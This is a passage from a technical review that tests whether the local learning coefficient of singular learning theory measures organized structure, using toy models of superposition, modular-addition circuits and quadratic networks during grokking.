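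The pentagon's learning coefficient, λ, is 7 whether the data contain five features or eight. In this respect the model behaves better than the linear networks, where spare hidden units raised λ. With eight features in the data, the octagon represents one more feature than the heptagon and its λ is higher by 3/2, but its loss is also slightly higher (0.1156 versus 0.1145). Among these polygons, then, λ does not simply track how well the network performs.

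### A constant in place of a feature

A third solution, which Chen and colleagues call 5⁺, shows what the coefficient measures. Like the pentagon, it has five arrows and no sixth, but its sixth bias is positive.

| Solution | Features represented | Sixth output | Directions that affect the loss | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | always 0 | 14 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺ | 5 | always 1/12 | 17 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
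| Hexagon | 6 | responds to the sixth feature | 17 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The sixth feature is active in one input out of six and averages ½ when active, so its overall average is 1/12. The 5⁺ solution gives this average as its sixth output for every input. Elhage and colleagues included biases in the model partly so that the network could set features it does not represent to their expected values. The constant lowers the loss by (1/12)², or about 0.007, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table.

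The 5⁺ solution and the hexagon have the same λ because each fixes three more parameters than the pentagon. In the hexagon, these are the direction and length of a new arrow and its bias. In 5⁺, the bias must be 1/12 and both weights must be zero. With the other five arrows and their biases fixed, the formula for the loss in Chen and colleagues shows that it rises near 5⁺ by approximately

(b₆ − 1/12)² + 0.093 ℓ²

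where b₆ is the sixth bias and ℓ is the length of the sixth arrow. A short sixth arrow would give the network a faint signal of the sixth feature, but it would also let the other five features leak into the sixth output, which costs more than the signal is worth. Two of the three extra parameters therefore count towards λ because the network does best, locally, by leaving the feature out.

5⁺ does learn an average, but that is a single number unrelated to the other features, whereas the hexagon's sixth arrow is part of an arrangement where every angle depends on the others. A measure of organized structure should distinguish the two solutions, but neither the learning coefficient nor the multiplicity, which is 1 in both, does so. Across the minimally singular solutions, λ rises with the number of features because each feature adds three parameters that the loss determines. Three unrelated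 numbers, each with a quadratic loss, would raise λ by the same amount.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, count represented features with the *participation ratio*. To compute it, they sum the squared arrow lengths, square that total, and divide by the sum of the fourth powers of the lengths. The ratio equals k when k arrows have the same nonzero length and the rest have length zero, so it distinguishes the hexagon, where it is 6, from the pentagon and 5⁺, where it is 5. In networks with 10,000 features, they found that the number of represented features rises continuously with the number of hidden units until the network represents them all. Such networks would let researchers compare λ with the number of represented features over a much wider range than five to eight.

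### Squares, where the loss is not smooth

When the network represents only four of the six features, their arrows point to the corners of a square, with neighboring arrows at right angles. Each arrow has length 1, and each feature has a bias of zero. An active feature therefore puts its neighbors' outputs at the threshold of their rectified linear units, where a tiny change in an angle or a bias can switch the interference on or off. The second derivatives of the loss depend on the direction of approach, so the Hessian does not give a single number of dimensions. For a network with only four features, Chen and colleagues list four possible coefficients for the square (4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5), depending on the direction of approach. For six features, they give no exact value and rely on sampling.

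The volume law does not require second derivatives, though, and a short calculation gives its exponent for the square with two unused features whose biases are negative. The four arrows and their biases have 12 parameters, and rotating the square does not change the loss, so 11 directions affect it. The two unused arrows add four more, because if one of them has a small length ℓ, its feature leaks into the outputs of the nearest arrows, whose zero biases do not absorb the leak, and the loss rises by ℓ²/18. Only the rotation and the two unused biases are free. In the other 15 directions the loss rises with the square of the distance, even though the steepness differs from side to side, so λ = 15/2 = 7.5.

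The square therefore has a higher coefficient than the pentagon, although it represents one fewer feature. The pentagon's negative biases allow its unused arrow to move a little without changing any output. The square's unused arrows must stay at zero, because moving them would change the output. As with 5⁺, the coefficient includes contributions from parameters for features the network has not learned.

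The sampled estimates suggest a different order. Some variants of the square represent only three, two, one or no features, because their other corners have large negative biases and never produce an output. The table gives the estimates for these variants, the full square, the pentagon and the hexagon. None of them has a constant output like that of 5⁺.

| Features represented | Estimated LLC | Sampler's step size (millionths) |
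|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 50 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 50 |

The estimates rise steadily with the number of features, but the sampler's step size may explain part of that rise, which weakens it as evidence for the structural reading. The sampler took 10,000 steps in every case, and the steps were up to a hundred times smaller for the solutions with few features. Chen and colleagues chose small steps there because larger ones moved the sampler into a different solution with a lower loss, which made the estimate negative. But steps that are too small can make an estimate too low, as Furman and Lau warned. The steps for the square were a fifth as large as those for the pentagon, which may explain why the square's estimate is 5.3 instead of 7.5.

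The estimates are closer to the exact values for the solutions with low loss, but they are not precise enough to show that 5⁺ and the hexagon have the same learning coefficient. Both exact values are 8.5, but the estimates are 9.9 for 5⁺ and 9.0 for the hexagon, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.6.

### Transitions with more data and with more training

The exact coefficients also predict which polygon a Bayesian learner will prefer. By the free-energy formula, the learner should prefer the pentagon, which has the lower λ, when the number of examples, n, is small, and the hexagon, which has the lower loss, when n is large. Chen and colleagues predicted that the switch would happen at n = 601, after correcting for the prior, which favors shorter arrows. Without the correction, the formula gives about 445.

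To test the prediction, they sampled from the posterior at various values of n, using ten datasets for each. They classified each sample by the number of corners of its polygon and the number of positive biases. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction. This is good evidence that λ affects Bayesian learning as the theory predicts. It doesn't help determine whether λ measures organization, because a pure count of dimensions would lead to the same prediction.

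The 5⁺ solution should never dominate, because it has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss. By the formula, it overtakes the pentagon only at about 1,600 examples, and by then the hexagon is ahead of both.

Chen and colleagues also used stochastic gradient descent to train networks on 1,000 examples, starting some near a square and others from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss stayed level for long periods, at values that matched the losses of the known solutions, and then dropped suddenly. The estimated LLC jumped at each drop. The longest sequence went from a variant of the square to a square with one constant output, then to the pentagon, then to 5⁺.

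They never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though this was the main transition in the posterior. They note that a Bayesian transition need not occur in training if the two solutions are far apart or a region of high loss lies between them. Training may get stuck at 5⁺ because the loss rises in every direction except the rotation, so a network there must increase its loss before it can grow a sixth arrow. At 4,000 examples, most of the Bayesian sampler's chains started at 5⁺, and they too rarely left.

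Chen and colleagues hypothesized the converse, that every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. They predicted a Bayesian transition from the square with one constant output to the pentagon at about 380 examples. That prediction uses sampled estimates of λ, which give a rise of 2, so it is only as reliable as the estimate for the square.

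*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes jumps in the LLC as moments when a new piece of internal structure forms. According to the estimates, that fits the step from four arrows to five. In the step from the pentagon to 5⁺, however, the exact coefficient rises by 3/2, as much as it would for a new feature, although the network represents the same five features as before and has only learned the average of the sixth. Someone who saw only the LLC could not tell this step from the arrival of a sixth feature.

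Neubauer and Assis later repeated the training experiments at ten levels of sparsity, ranging from one active feature per input to several. Across 4,000 runs, solutions with lower loss generally had higher LLC estimates, but Neubauer and Assis caution that only comparisons within one level of sparsity are meaningful. Networks that started near a random square seldom became hexagons and often kept one or more features with no working output.

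With the densest data, two quite different arrangements had nearly the same low loss. One was a hexagon with positive biases, and the other was a triangle that used one of the two hidden dimensions for a single feature and squeezed the other five into the remaining dimension. Comparing their exact coefficients would test whether λ can distinguish arrangements with nearly equal loss.

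## Modular addition: the coefficient against the number of circuits

In the toy model of superposition, each extra feature removed an error that the other features could not. Networks that learn modular addition, by contrast, often form several circuits that all compute the same answer, and the number of circuits varies between training runs. Researchers can therefore compare networks with different numbers of circuits while keeping the task and architecture the same.

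### The task and its circuits

The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by p, a prime. With p = 53, 50 + 10 gives 7. There are p² pairs, or 2,809 for p = 53. Researchers train a network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. Memorizing the training pairs does not help on the test, so a network that passes must have learned a general method.

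In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method that small transformers learn. It uses a frequency k, a whole number from 1 to (p − 1)/2. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of their sum, and because a full turn leads back to the start, multiples of p drop out. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score

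cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

A single frequency separates the right answer from the wrong ones only narrowly. With p = 53 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.993. If the network adds the scores from k = 10, the correct answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 1.77, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on the other. Adding the second frequency widens the lead from 0.007 to 0.23, so networks tend to use several. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight, and predicts that the number of features needed for a clear lead grows with the logarithm of p.

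Each frequency counts as one circuit here. Researchers can count the circuits from the embedding, the list of values with which the network represents each number. For each frequency, they project the embedding onto that frequency's two directions and check whether the numbers form a near-perfect circle. Counting neurons would not work as well, because the same method can use different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed how strongly the training signal reached each neuron, and the same Fourier method spread from about 154 effective neurons to 254, out of 256.

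### The 2023 experiments

At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, Panickssery and Vaintrob compared the learning coefficient with the number of circuits. They published their code as *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo primes up to 53, and estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) with Lau and colleagues' sampler. For each prime, they averaged five experiments. One example network in the code represents each number by 12 values and has 48 hidden units.

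For a given architecture, the estimate rose almost in a straight line with p, at about 8p. The prediction for a single circuit was 4p. A simple count gives the same figure: a circle needs two coordinates for each of the p numbers where the network reads its inputs, and two more for each number where it scores the answers. Larger networks had slightly higher estimates, but the increase was much smaller than the increase in size. (In the quadratic networks of *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the LLC grows in proportion to width.)

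At p = 53, the networks had learned between four and seven circuits, yet their estimated coefficients were within about 10% of each other. If every circuit added the same amount, the estimate for a network with seven circuits would be 75% higher than for a network with four.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also trained networks on random tables, which assign an arbitrary answer to each pair, except that (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer. Apart from a constant offset, the estimate for these networks was almost exactly 0.8p², the number of training pairs, since they trained on 80% of the table. They put most trust in the results for p between 5 and 25, which cover only five table sizes. The quadratic fit was worse for larger tables, which they thought a larger network would correct. At p = 23, the two formulas give 184 for a network that has learned modular addition and 423 for one that has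 memorized a random table.

The network had fewer different entries to memorize than training pairs. If Panickssery and Vaintrob drew the 80% at random from all ordered pairs, a table with p = 25 has 500 training pairs but only about 308 different entries, because most of the pairs also occur in reverse order.

### A factor of two

This appears to be the study that Vaintrob's defender credited with "very good precision" in the discussion quoted earlier. The quality of the fit depends on the units. Panickssery and Vaintrob define the learning coefficient as the number d in a volume law with exponent d/2, so their coefficient is 2λ, the effective dimension. The prediction of 4p is also a dimension, but the estimator they used returns λ.

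*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) illustrates this with linear networks that have 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs. Their effective dimension is 200r − r², so λ is half that, 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates has the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², whose coefficients are about 13% smaller than those of λ and less than half those of the effective dimension.

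Panickssery and Vaintrob do not mention doubling the estimator's output. The table shows what their results mean in each case.

| Network | Reported value | Dimension if the value is λ | Dimension if they had doubled λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 8p | 16p, four times the prediction for one circuit | 8p, twice the prediction |
| Random table | 0.8p² | 1.6p², two per training pair | 0.8p², one per training pair |

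The last column agrees with the idea that each memorized entry takes up about one dimension. Vaintrob called this idea folklore in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a discussion with Kaarel. In either case, the coefficient grows with p as predicted, but its size for modular addition differs from the prediction by a factor of two or four.

If 8p is λ, it equals the sum for four circuits, each of which has 4p dimensions and adds 2p to λ. Every network had at least four circuits, but for seven circuits the same sum is 14p. At p = 53, that is 742, compared with 424 for 8p. Simple addition therefore fails even in the units most favorable to it.

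Another check is to divide the estimate by nβ, which gives the average rise in the loss under the random moves. If Panickssery and Vaintrob used the recommended temperature, β = 1/log n, then a λ of 250 for the random table with p = 25 and 500 training pairs means that the random moves raised the loss by 3.1. Guessing uniformly among 25 answers gives a loss of log 25, or 3.2. A λ of 500 would mean a rise of 6.2, to a loss much worse than guessing. This makes it more likely that the reported values are doubled. It also suggests that the moves erased most or all of what the network had memorized.

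The close match to 0.8p² is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If the random moves reduce any network to guessing, the estimated λ is about n · log p / log n, where n is the number of training pairs. This is close to n/2, because n is close to p². Doubling it would therefore give about 0.8p² even if the weights stored the table in some other number of dimensions.

For modular addition at p = 53 with 80% of the pairs in the training set, the same calculation gives a rise in loss of 0.7 if the reported values are doubled and 1.5 if they are not. Guessing would give a loss of 4.0. The sampled networks could still add to some extent but were far from the minimum.

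### Why extra circuits might not count

Panickssery and Vaintrob explain the result geometrically. The weight settings that implement a circuit form a sheet in weight space. If one circuit is enough for a nearly minimal loss, every point on every sheet is a near-minimum, and a network with several circuits lies where their sheets cross. The simplest example is the loss x²y², which is zero on two crossing lines and has the same λ as a loss with only one of those lines, such as x². For c circuits that each fix q separate weight directions, λ is q/2 regardless of c. The multiplicity m equals c, so the number of circuits affects the free energy only through the weak log log n term.

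They also suggest that a near-minimum might require at least two circuits, which could explain why they found 8p instead of 4p. They state that λ at the crossing still equals λ on a single sheet, but this is not true in general. Take three circuits with one weight each, where a weight of zero means that the circuit works, and let the loss be

x²y² + y²z² + x²z²

The loss is zero whenever two of the circuits work. λ is 1 along each line of zero loss but ¾ at the origin, where all three work. More generally, if any k of the c circuits are enough, λ at the crossing is

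(q/2) · c/(c − k + 1)

With k = 2, going from four circuits to seven lowers λ by an eighth. The effective dimension would be about 5.3p with four circuits and 4.7p with seven, so this version does not reproduce 8p either. A 10% spread over a few noisy runs is roughly compatible with such a small decline, and also with no change.

Panickssery and Vaintrob contrast the LLC with a count of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues. If any one circuit is enough, the loss has no quadratic curvature at the crossing, so the count is zero, as it is for x²y². If every circuit has to work, the count is proportional to the number of circuits. They present this as a theoretical argument, and the estimated LLC followed neither pattern.

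The theorem of Muta and Imaizumi implies that if seven circuits gave the Hessian a rank of 28p, the exact λ would have to be at least 14p. The exact LLC therefore cannot stay independent of the number of circuits while the Hessian rank grows in proportion to that number. An estimated LLC can, because the estimate does not measure the exact exponent when its random moves raise the loss substantially.

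Panickssery and Vaintrob expected the independence to hold only in a middle range of regularization, the penalty on large weights that limits how strongly each circuit affects the scores. With strong regularization the circuits are weak, and they expected the number of circuits to multiply the coefficient. With very little regularization, they expected the estimate to break down. *Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits* points out that once a network classifies every training pair correctly, it can lower its loss further by scaling up all its scores. Without a penalty, the loss therefore has no exact minimum. Panickssery and Vaintrob did not report testing these predictions.

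### Circuits that drop out as the tolerated loss rises

In later posts, Vaintrob developed a different account, in which the coefficient depends on how much loss one tolerates. *Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits* compares circuits to forecasters with independent information. The circuits' scores add, so their odds multiply. If each circuit alone gives the right answer odds of 100 to 1, two circuits together have an error of about 1 in 10,000, and three about 1 in a million.

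*The memorization generalization spectrum and learning* assigns each circuit a complexity, roughly the information needed to specify it, and an amount by which it reduces the logarithm of the error. The learning coefficient at a given level of precision is the ratio of complexity to this reduction, which matches the reading of λ as bits per halving of the loss. Vaintrob adds that all the Fourier circuits for modular addition have the same complexity. If they also reduce the log error equally, seven circuits have 75% more total complexity than four and reduce the log error by 75% more, so the ratio does not change. On this account, the coefficient measures complexity per unit of improvement, so it cannot show how many circuits of the same kind a network has.

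The same reasoning explains why the coefficient grows with p. A memorized entry adds about one unit of complexity but helps with only one of the p² inputs, so its ratio is about p². A Fourier circuit adds about p units and helps with every input, so its ratio is about p. Vaintrob leaves out constant factors and sometimes logarithms, so these estimates cannot determine whether the coefficient should be 4p or 8p.

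Vaintrob recommends *tempering*, which means adding increasing noise to a trained network. *The generalization phase diagram* describes it as a way to find out which kinds of generalization a network contains. As the tolerated loss rises, the least efficient circuits, those that achieve the least for their complexity, should disappear first. In modular addition, the memorized entries should disappear before the Fourier circuits. They are often also the first to form, because training tends to favor small circuits over efficient ones.

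The 2023 estimates agree with the predicted growth in p, but they do not show circuits disappearing one at a time. They also suggest why a few extra circuits made so little difference. If each circuit gives odds of 100 to 1, going from four circuits to three raises the error from about 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. That change is too small to detect with a sampler whose random moves raise the loss by 0.7 or more. If the tolerance were below 1 in a million, all four circuits would be necessary, and the weights of all four should count toward the coefficient.

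A related problem, raised in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, is that Watanabe's formula is exact only if the idealized loss equals the true loss in the limit of unlimited data. In modular addition, even the difference between a discrete and a continuous Fourier transform breaks this condition. The reported values are therefore better understood as describing the loss at one tolerance than as the limiting exponent λ.

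### Number, kind and the random table

These experiments count against the idea that the learning coefficient measures the number of mechanisms. They also count against a simple version of the effective-dimension reading, in which λ adds up all the weight directions that the circuits use. The estimate seems to follow the number of directions that matter at the sampler's tolerance, and duplicate circuits add few of those.

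However, this evidence is limited. It comes from a short project with about five networks per prime, and the number of circuits varied by less than a factor of two. Networks with more circuits also usually reach a lower loss, so the project did not compare networks at equal loss.

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with the same design at p = 53, of which 168 grokked, and estimated the LLC before and after the jump in test accuracy. Lakkapragada wanted to relate the change in free energy to the time a network takes to grok, and did not count the circuits. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) uses half the number of active Fourier coefficients as a stand-in for λ, so the measure grows with the number of frequencies by construction. According to the paper, the true λ can be much smaller.

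Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compared the LLC with the number of features a network effectively uses. They calculated this number with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the first network's activations down into a larger set of features. In a network learning addition modulo 53, the number of features and the LLC had a correlation of 0.91 over the course of training, but the number of features dropped sharply when the network began to generalize, whereas the LLC declined smoothly. The high correlation mostly shows that both measures fall as a network moves from memorizing to generalizing, and does not show that the LLC would distinguish four Fourier circuits from seven.

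λ grows linearly for modular addition and quadratically for random tables. This is the clearest contrast bearing on whether λ reflects the kind of mechanism, but the networks learned different data, and a random table requires more information however a network stores it. A stricter test would compare different mechanisms for the same task, such as the clock and the pizza, two versions of the Fourier circuit that researchers have described. The clock adds the two angles, while the pizza averages the two points on the circle, which gives a weak signal when they lie on opposite sides. Panickssery and Vaintrob wrote a test to tell the two circuits apart but did not report whether λ differs between them. This comparison may also be less useful than it seemed, since Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the architectures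 associated with the clock and the pizza do not learn distinct circuits.

The random table, an unorganized control, gives a clearer result. It contains no rule apart from its symmetry, yet for all but the smallest tables its coefficient is higher than that of a network with several Fourier circuits, and the gap widens as p grows. A measure of organized structure should be lower for the random table. A low coefficient might still indicate that a network has found a rule, provided the networks being compared have the same architecture. Lakkapragada mentions a sine-wave fitting experiment with differing architectures, in which a wide network that memorized the data had a lower estimated LLC than a linear model that used the correct Fourier components. Lakkapragada attributes this to the wide network's much greater degeneracy.

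## Modular addition in quadratic networks: why the coefficient grows with width

In the 2023 experiments on modular addition, larger networks had only slightly higher estimated local learning coefficients. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Ben Cullen, Sergio Estan-Ruiz, Riva Danait and Jiayi Li instead found that the estimate rose in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width learned to add. They also derived a formula that predicts this growth.

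### One term for each neuron

A quadratic network has two layers, and its hidden neurons square their input. For modular addition it has 2p inputs, one for each value of the first number and one for each value of the second. To enter a and b, one sets the two matching inputs to 1 and the rest to 0. With K hidden neurons, the network gives each candidate answer c the score

score of c = sum over the K neurons of v_c · (u_a + w_b)²

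where u and w are a neuron's input weights for the two numbers and v holds its output weights. The square contains the product 2u_a·w_b, which lets the network combine a and b. Cullen and colleagues call each neuron's term an atom. It has rank one, because one list of input weights and one list of output weights determine it completely.

The formula for λ follows from counting the ways in which the weights can change the function:

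1. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights, or 3p in total.
2. Doubling a neuron's input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing, so only 3p − 1 directions affect what the neuron computes.
3. If the K neurons are in general position, meaning that no special relation links their weights, these directions do not overlap. The function can then change in K(3p − 1) independent ways.
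4. The squared-error loss is quadratic in each of these and flat in the remaining directions, so each one adds ½ to λ.

The result is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

λ is half the dimension of the set of functions that K atoms can represent. It stops growing once the network can compute every quadratic function of its inputs. Cullen and colleagues also give formulas for a network with a single output and bias terms. With four inputs, these give λ = 3, 5 and 6.5 for one, two and three independent neurons, and 7.5 for four or more.

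The main formula depends on modular addition only through the number of inputs and outputs. λ would be the same for any other task with as many inputs and outputs that the network solves exactly with K neurons in general position. The formula therefore only counts dimensions and contains nothing about Fourier circuits.

### Testing the growth

Cullen and colleagues trained networks with several values of p and several widths. The final estimated LLC rose linearly with p at fixed width, and linearly with width at fixed p. They concluded that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant neurons added, because redundant neurons would leave the LLC unchanged.

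The experiment tests the formula only up to a scale factor. When Cullen and colleagues changed the sampler's localization strength and step size for a single trained network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. They therefore used the same sampler settings throughout and treated the scale of the estimates as arbitrary.

The estimator's settings also rule out a match between the estimates and the formula in absolute terms. With nβ set to 30, the estimate is 30 times the average rise in the loss. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives λ = 80,896, which would require the loss to rise by about 2,700 per training pair. A network that always outputs the average answer has a loss of only about 0.5 per pair. With a localization strength of 5, the estimator gives a direction less than half its full weight if the loss has a curvature below about 0.17 in that direction. A wider network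 could therefore have a higher estimate partly because its loss curves more sharply.

The conclusion about redundant neurons is doubtful too, because redundant neurons can raise λ. In the linear networks, spare hidden units raised it even though the network learned nothing new. In a quadratic network, a neuron with nonzero input weights but all-zero output weights contributes nothing to the function, yet changing any of its output weights would raise the loss. As long as the network has fewer neurons than training pairs, such a neuron typically adds p/2 to λ. For p = 53 that is 26.5, compared with 79 for an active neuron in the formula. Like active neurons, spare neurons of this kind would make λ rise linearly with both p and K. Only the slope would differ, and the estimates are not reliable enough to measure it.

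### The LLC during grokking

Cullen and colleagues followed the LLC through training for p = 53 and K = 1,024, averaging over 100 random seeds. They trained on 40% of the pairs and estimated the LLC on only those pairs. The training loss fell quickly and the networks soon classified nearly all the training pairs correctly, but they did poorly on the rest for a long time. The LLC rose to a peak during this period, then declined as test accuracy climbed sharply, and eventually leveled off.

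The curves looked similar for other values of p, other widths and other training settings. With higher learning rates, the peak LLC was lower and the networks spent less time fitting the training pairs without generalizing. Cullen and colleagues regard this as consistent with singular learning theory but do not derive it from the theory.

In their 2023 post *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob reported that the LLC estimate tracks test performance during training. A reader could not tell from the LLC curve when generalization began and suggested that the falling training loss might explain the curve's shape. This objection is weaker for the 2026 curves, because the LLC fell after training accuracy had leveled off.

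A network can change a great deal while its training loss barely moves. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 ReLU networks on addition modulo 31. Over one stretch of training, the training loss varied by less than 8% in every run, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The share of the hidden layer's activity that depends only on a + b grew from about 2% to 12%. Estimating the LLC over such a stretch would show whether it responds to a new mechanism when the loss is nearly constant.

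Cullen and colleagues compared the LLC with the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. They estimated the trace from the curvature along 100 random directions. The trace and the LLC rose and fell together until the networks had generalized. After that, the LLC kept falling to its plateau, but the trace began to rise.

This can happen because the trace depends on steepness, while λ depends on the number of directions in which the loss rises. The loss x² + y² has a trace of 4 and λ = 1, whereas 100x² has a trace of 200 and λ = ½. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, simplified the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still affected it.

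The estimator's formula supports this explanation. If the loss had become steeper everywhere, the estimate would have risen too. A higher trace with a lower estimate implies, at least where the loss is roughly quadratic, that the curvature became concentrated in fewer directions. The LLC therefore gives information that the average curvature does not. But a smaller effective dimension is enough to explain the higher trace and lower estimate, so they do not favor the structural reading.

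### The ordering of memorizing and generalizing solutions

Cullen and colleagues explain the decline as a move from a memorizing solution with a high λ to a generalizing solution with a low one. At comparable loss, a Bayesian learner would favor the generalizing solution. Their formulas do not directly imply that this solution has the lower λ.

For the memorizing solution, they assume that the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights fit the training data. This assumption puts λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. The table compares these bounds with the generic formula, for p = 53 and K = 1,024.

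| Solution | Directions that affect the loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Generic solution, all weights | 161,792 | 80,896 |
| Memorizing solution, output weights only, upper bound | 54,272 | 27,136 |
| Memorizing solution, output weights only, lower bound | 5,565 | about 2,783 |
| Generalizing solution with 156 effective neurons | 24,648 | 12,324 |

If the generalizing solution were generic, its λ would be about three times the upper bound for memorizing, which would reverse the claimed order. Cullen and colleagues partly address this in a remark, where they describe the generic formula as a reference value. They note that a trained network may amount to fewer distinct, nonzero atoms, in which case this number of effective neurons replaces K.

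For λ to fall below 27,136, the upper bound for the memorizing solution, the network can have at most 343 effective neurons, a third of its width. To fall below the lower bound, it can have at most 35. The relevant limit is 343, because 1,024 neurons with random input weights give linearly independent outputs on the roughly 1,123 training pairs, so the memorizing solution reaches its upper bound.

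Trained networks of this kind may well have so few effective neurons. In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) studied almost the same network and constructed exact solutions with four or six neurons per frequency. For p = 53, which has 26 frequencies, this gives roughly 105 to 156 neurons and a λ of about 8,300 to 12,300. Around 95% of the solutions found by gradient descent with weight decay matched these constructions.

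But the number of neurons in these constructions depends on p, not on the width. If the trained networks had no other effective neurons, the formula would predict a λ that stays constant as the width grows and rises with the square of p. The estimates instead rose linearly with both the width and p. The ordering and the observed growth can both hold only if the number of effective neurons increases in proportion to the width while remaining below a third of it. Cullen and colleagues do not report measuring this number.

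Another weakness of the comparison is that the memorizing bound is a refined coefficient, with only the output weights varying, while the generic formula covers all the weights. Letting the hidden weights vary too could raise the memorizing value, but not by much. The training loss depends on 1,123 × 53, or about 59,500, output values. If every direction is either quadratic or flat, as the formula assumes, λ cannot exceed half that number, so the memorizing solution has a λ between 27,136 and about 29,750.

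The same limit applies to the generalizing solution, so the value of 80,896 is impossible on the training loss. Even with all 2,809 pairs, the limit is only about 74,400. The formula overcounts because it assumes that the inputs can take any values, whereas the network receives only pairs of single numbers. For example, adding a constant to all of a neuron's weights for a and subtracting it from all its weights for b doesn't change the output for any actual pair. On the training pairs, linear growth at the formula's rate could continue only to about 380 neurons.

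This helps the account of grokking. The memorizing solution already has close to the highest possible λ on the training loss, so a generalizing solution's λ cannot be much higher. It can be much lower only if the neurons are related in some special way.

### Neurons that share frequencies

Theory suggests what this relation is. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied quadratic networks that separate the right answer from the wrong ones by the widest margin possible for a given size of weights. They proved that if such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each neuron uses a single frequency and the network uses every frequency. According to *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), the phases, or horizontal shifts, of the two input waves must also add up to the phase of the output wave.

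Neurons like these are not in general position, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that special relations among the atoms can make the dimension smaller than their formula predicts. For p = 53, single-frequency neurons can produce only 208 independent patterns over the pairs, apart from a constant, no matter how many there are, so changes to the output weights can alter the function in at most 53 × 208 = 11,024 independent ways. A similar count for the input weights gives at most 21,840.

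The Hessian of such a network has a rank of at most 32,864 at any width, while the Hessian of the memorizing solution with 1,024 neurons has a rank of at least 54,272. This supports the claimed ordering but does not prove it, because half the Hessian's rank is only a lower bound on λ, and flatter directions could increase λ for the generalizing solution.

In this case organization affects the effective dimension, because neurons tuned to the same frequency constrain overlapping sets of directions, while unrelated neurons constrain separate ones. A low λ relative to the size of the network could then indicate that its neurons share a pattern, but not how many circuits it has. With squared error, each frequency removes a separate part of the loss, so a network whose neurons each use a single frequency needs all 26 frequencies to give exact answers for p = 53. The number of circuits would then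 be the same at every width, so additional circuits could not explain growth in the LLC.

The trained networks may not have reached this ideal form. Some neurons could mix frequencies, spare neurons could add to λ, or differences in steepness could affect the sampler's estimate. A Fourier analysis of the trained networks would help to separate these explanations, but Cullen and colleagues did not report one.

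### Why width mattered less in the 2023 networks

The coefficient depends less on width in the 2023 networks of Panickssery and Vaintrob, and several differences from these quadratic networks could explain this. The hidden neurons in the 2023 networks receive learned values instead of the numbers themselves, with 12 values for each number in the example from the code. An extra hidden neuron there has at most 24 input weights, compared with 106 in a quadratic network for p = 53. The 12 values also have room for only six separate circles.

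According to *Interpreting modular addition in MLPs*, networks with one hidden layer tend to use a broad range of frequencies, while transformers use only a few. A network assembled from random neurons of the right form was more than 95% accurate with 256 neurons and 100% accurate with 512. The computation is spread over many neurons, and adding more can still improve the result. This fits the view of Cullen and colleagues that wide networks are more than narrow networks with redundant neurons added.

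The loss function could matter as much as the architecture. Panickssery and Vaintrob used cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. A few frequencies are enough for this, and more are largely redundant. Squared error requires a particular score for every answer, so leaving out a frequency always increases the loss.

The estimates are not comparable either. The 2023 sampler moved only at right angles to the gradient and, in the published example, used a step size of 0.001, while the 2026 sampler could move in any direction and used a step size of 0.0001. The largest network in the 2023 comparison was also only a little over three times as large as the smallest.

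The two studies differ in all these features at once, so they do not show which of them makes the coefficient grow with width. Training the 2023 architecture with squared error and measuring its coefficient with the same sampler at several widths would separate the effect of the loss from that of the architecture.

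## Programs run with errors, and networks under compression

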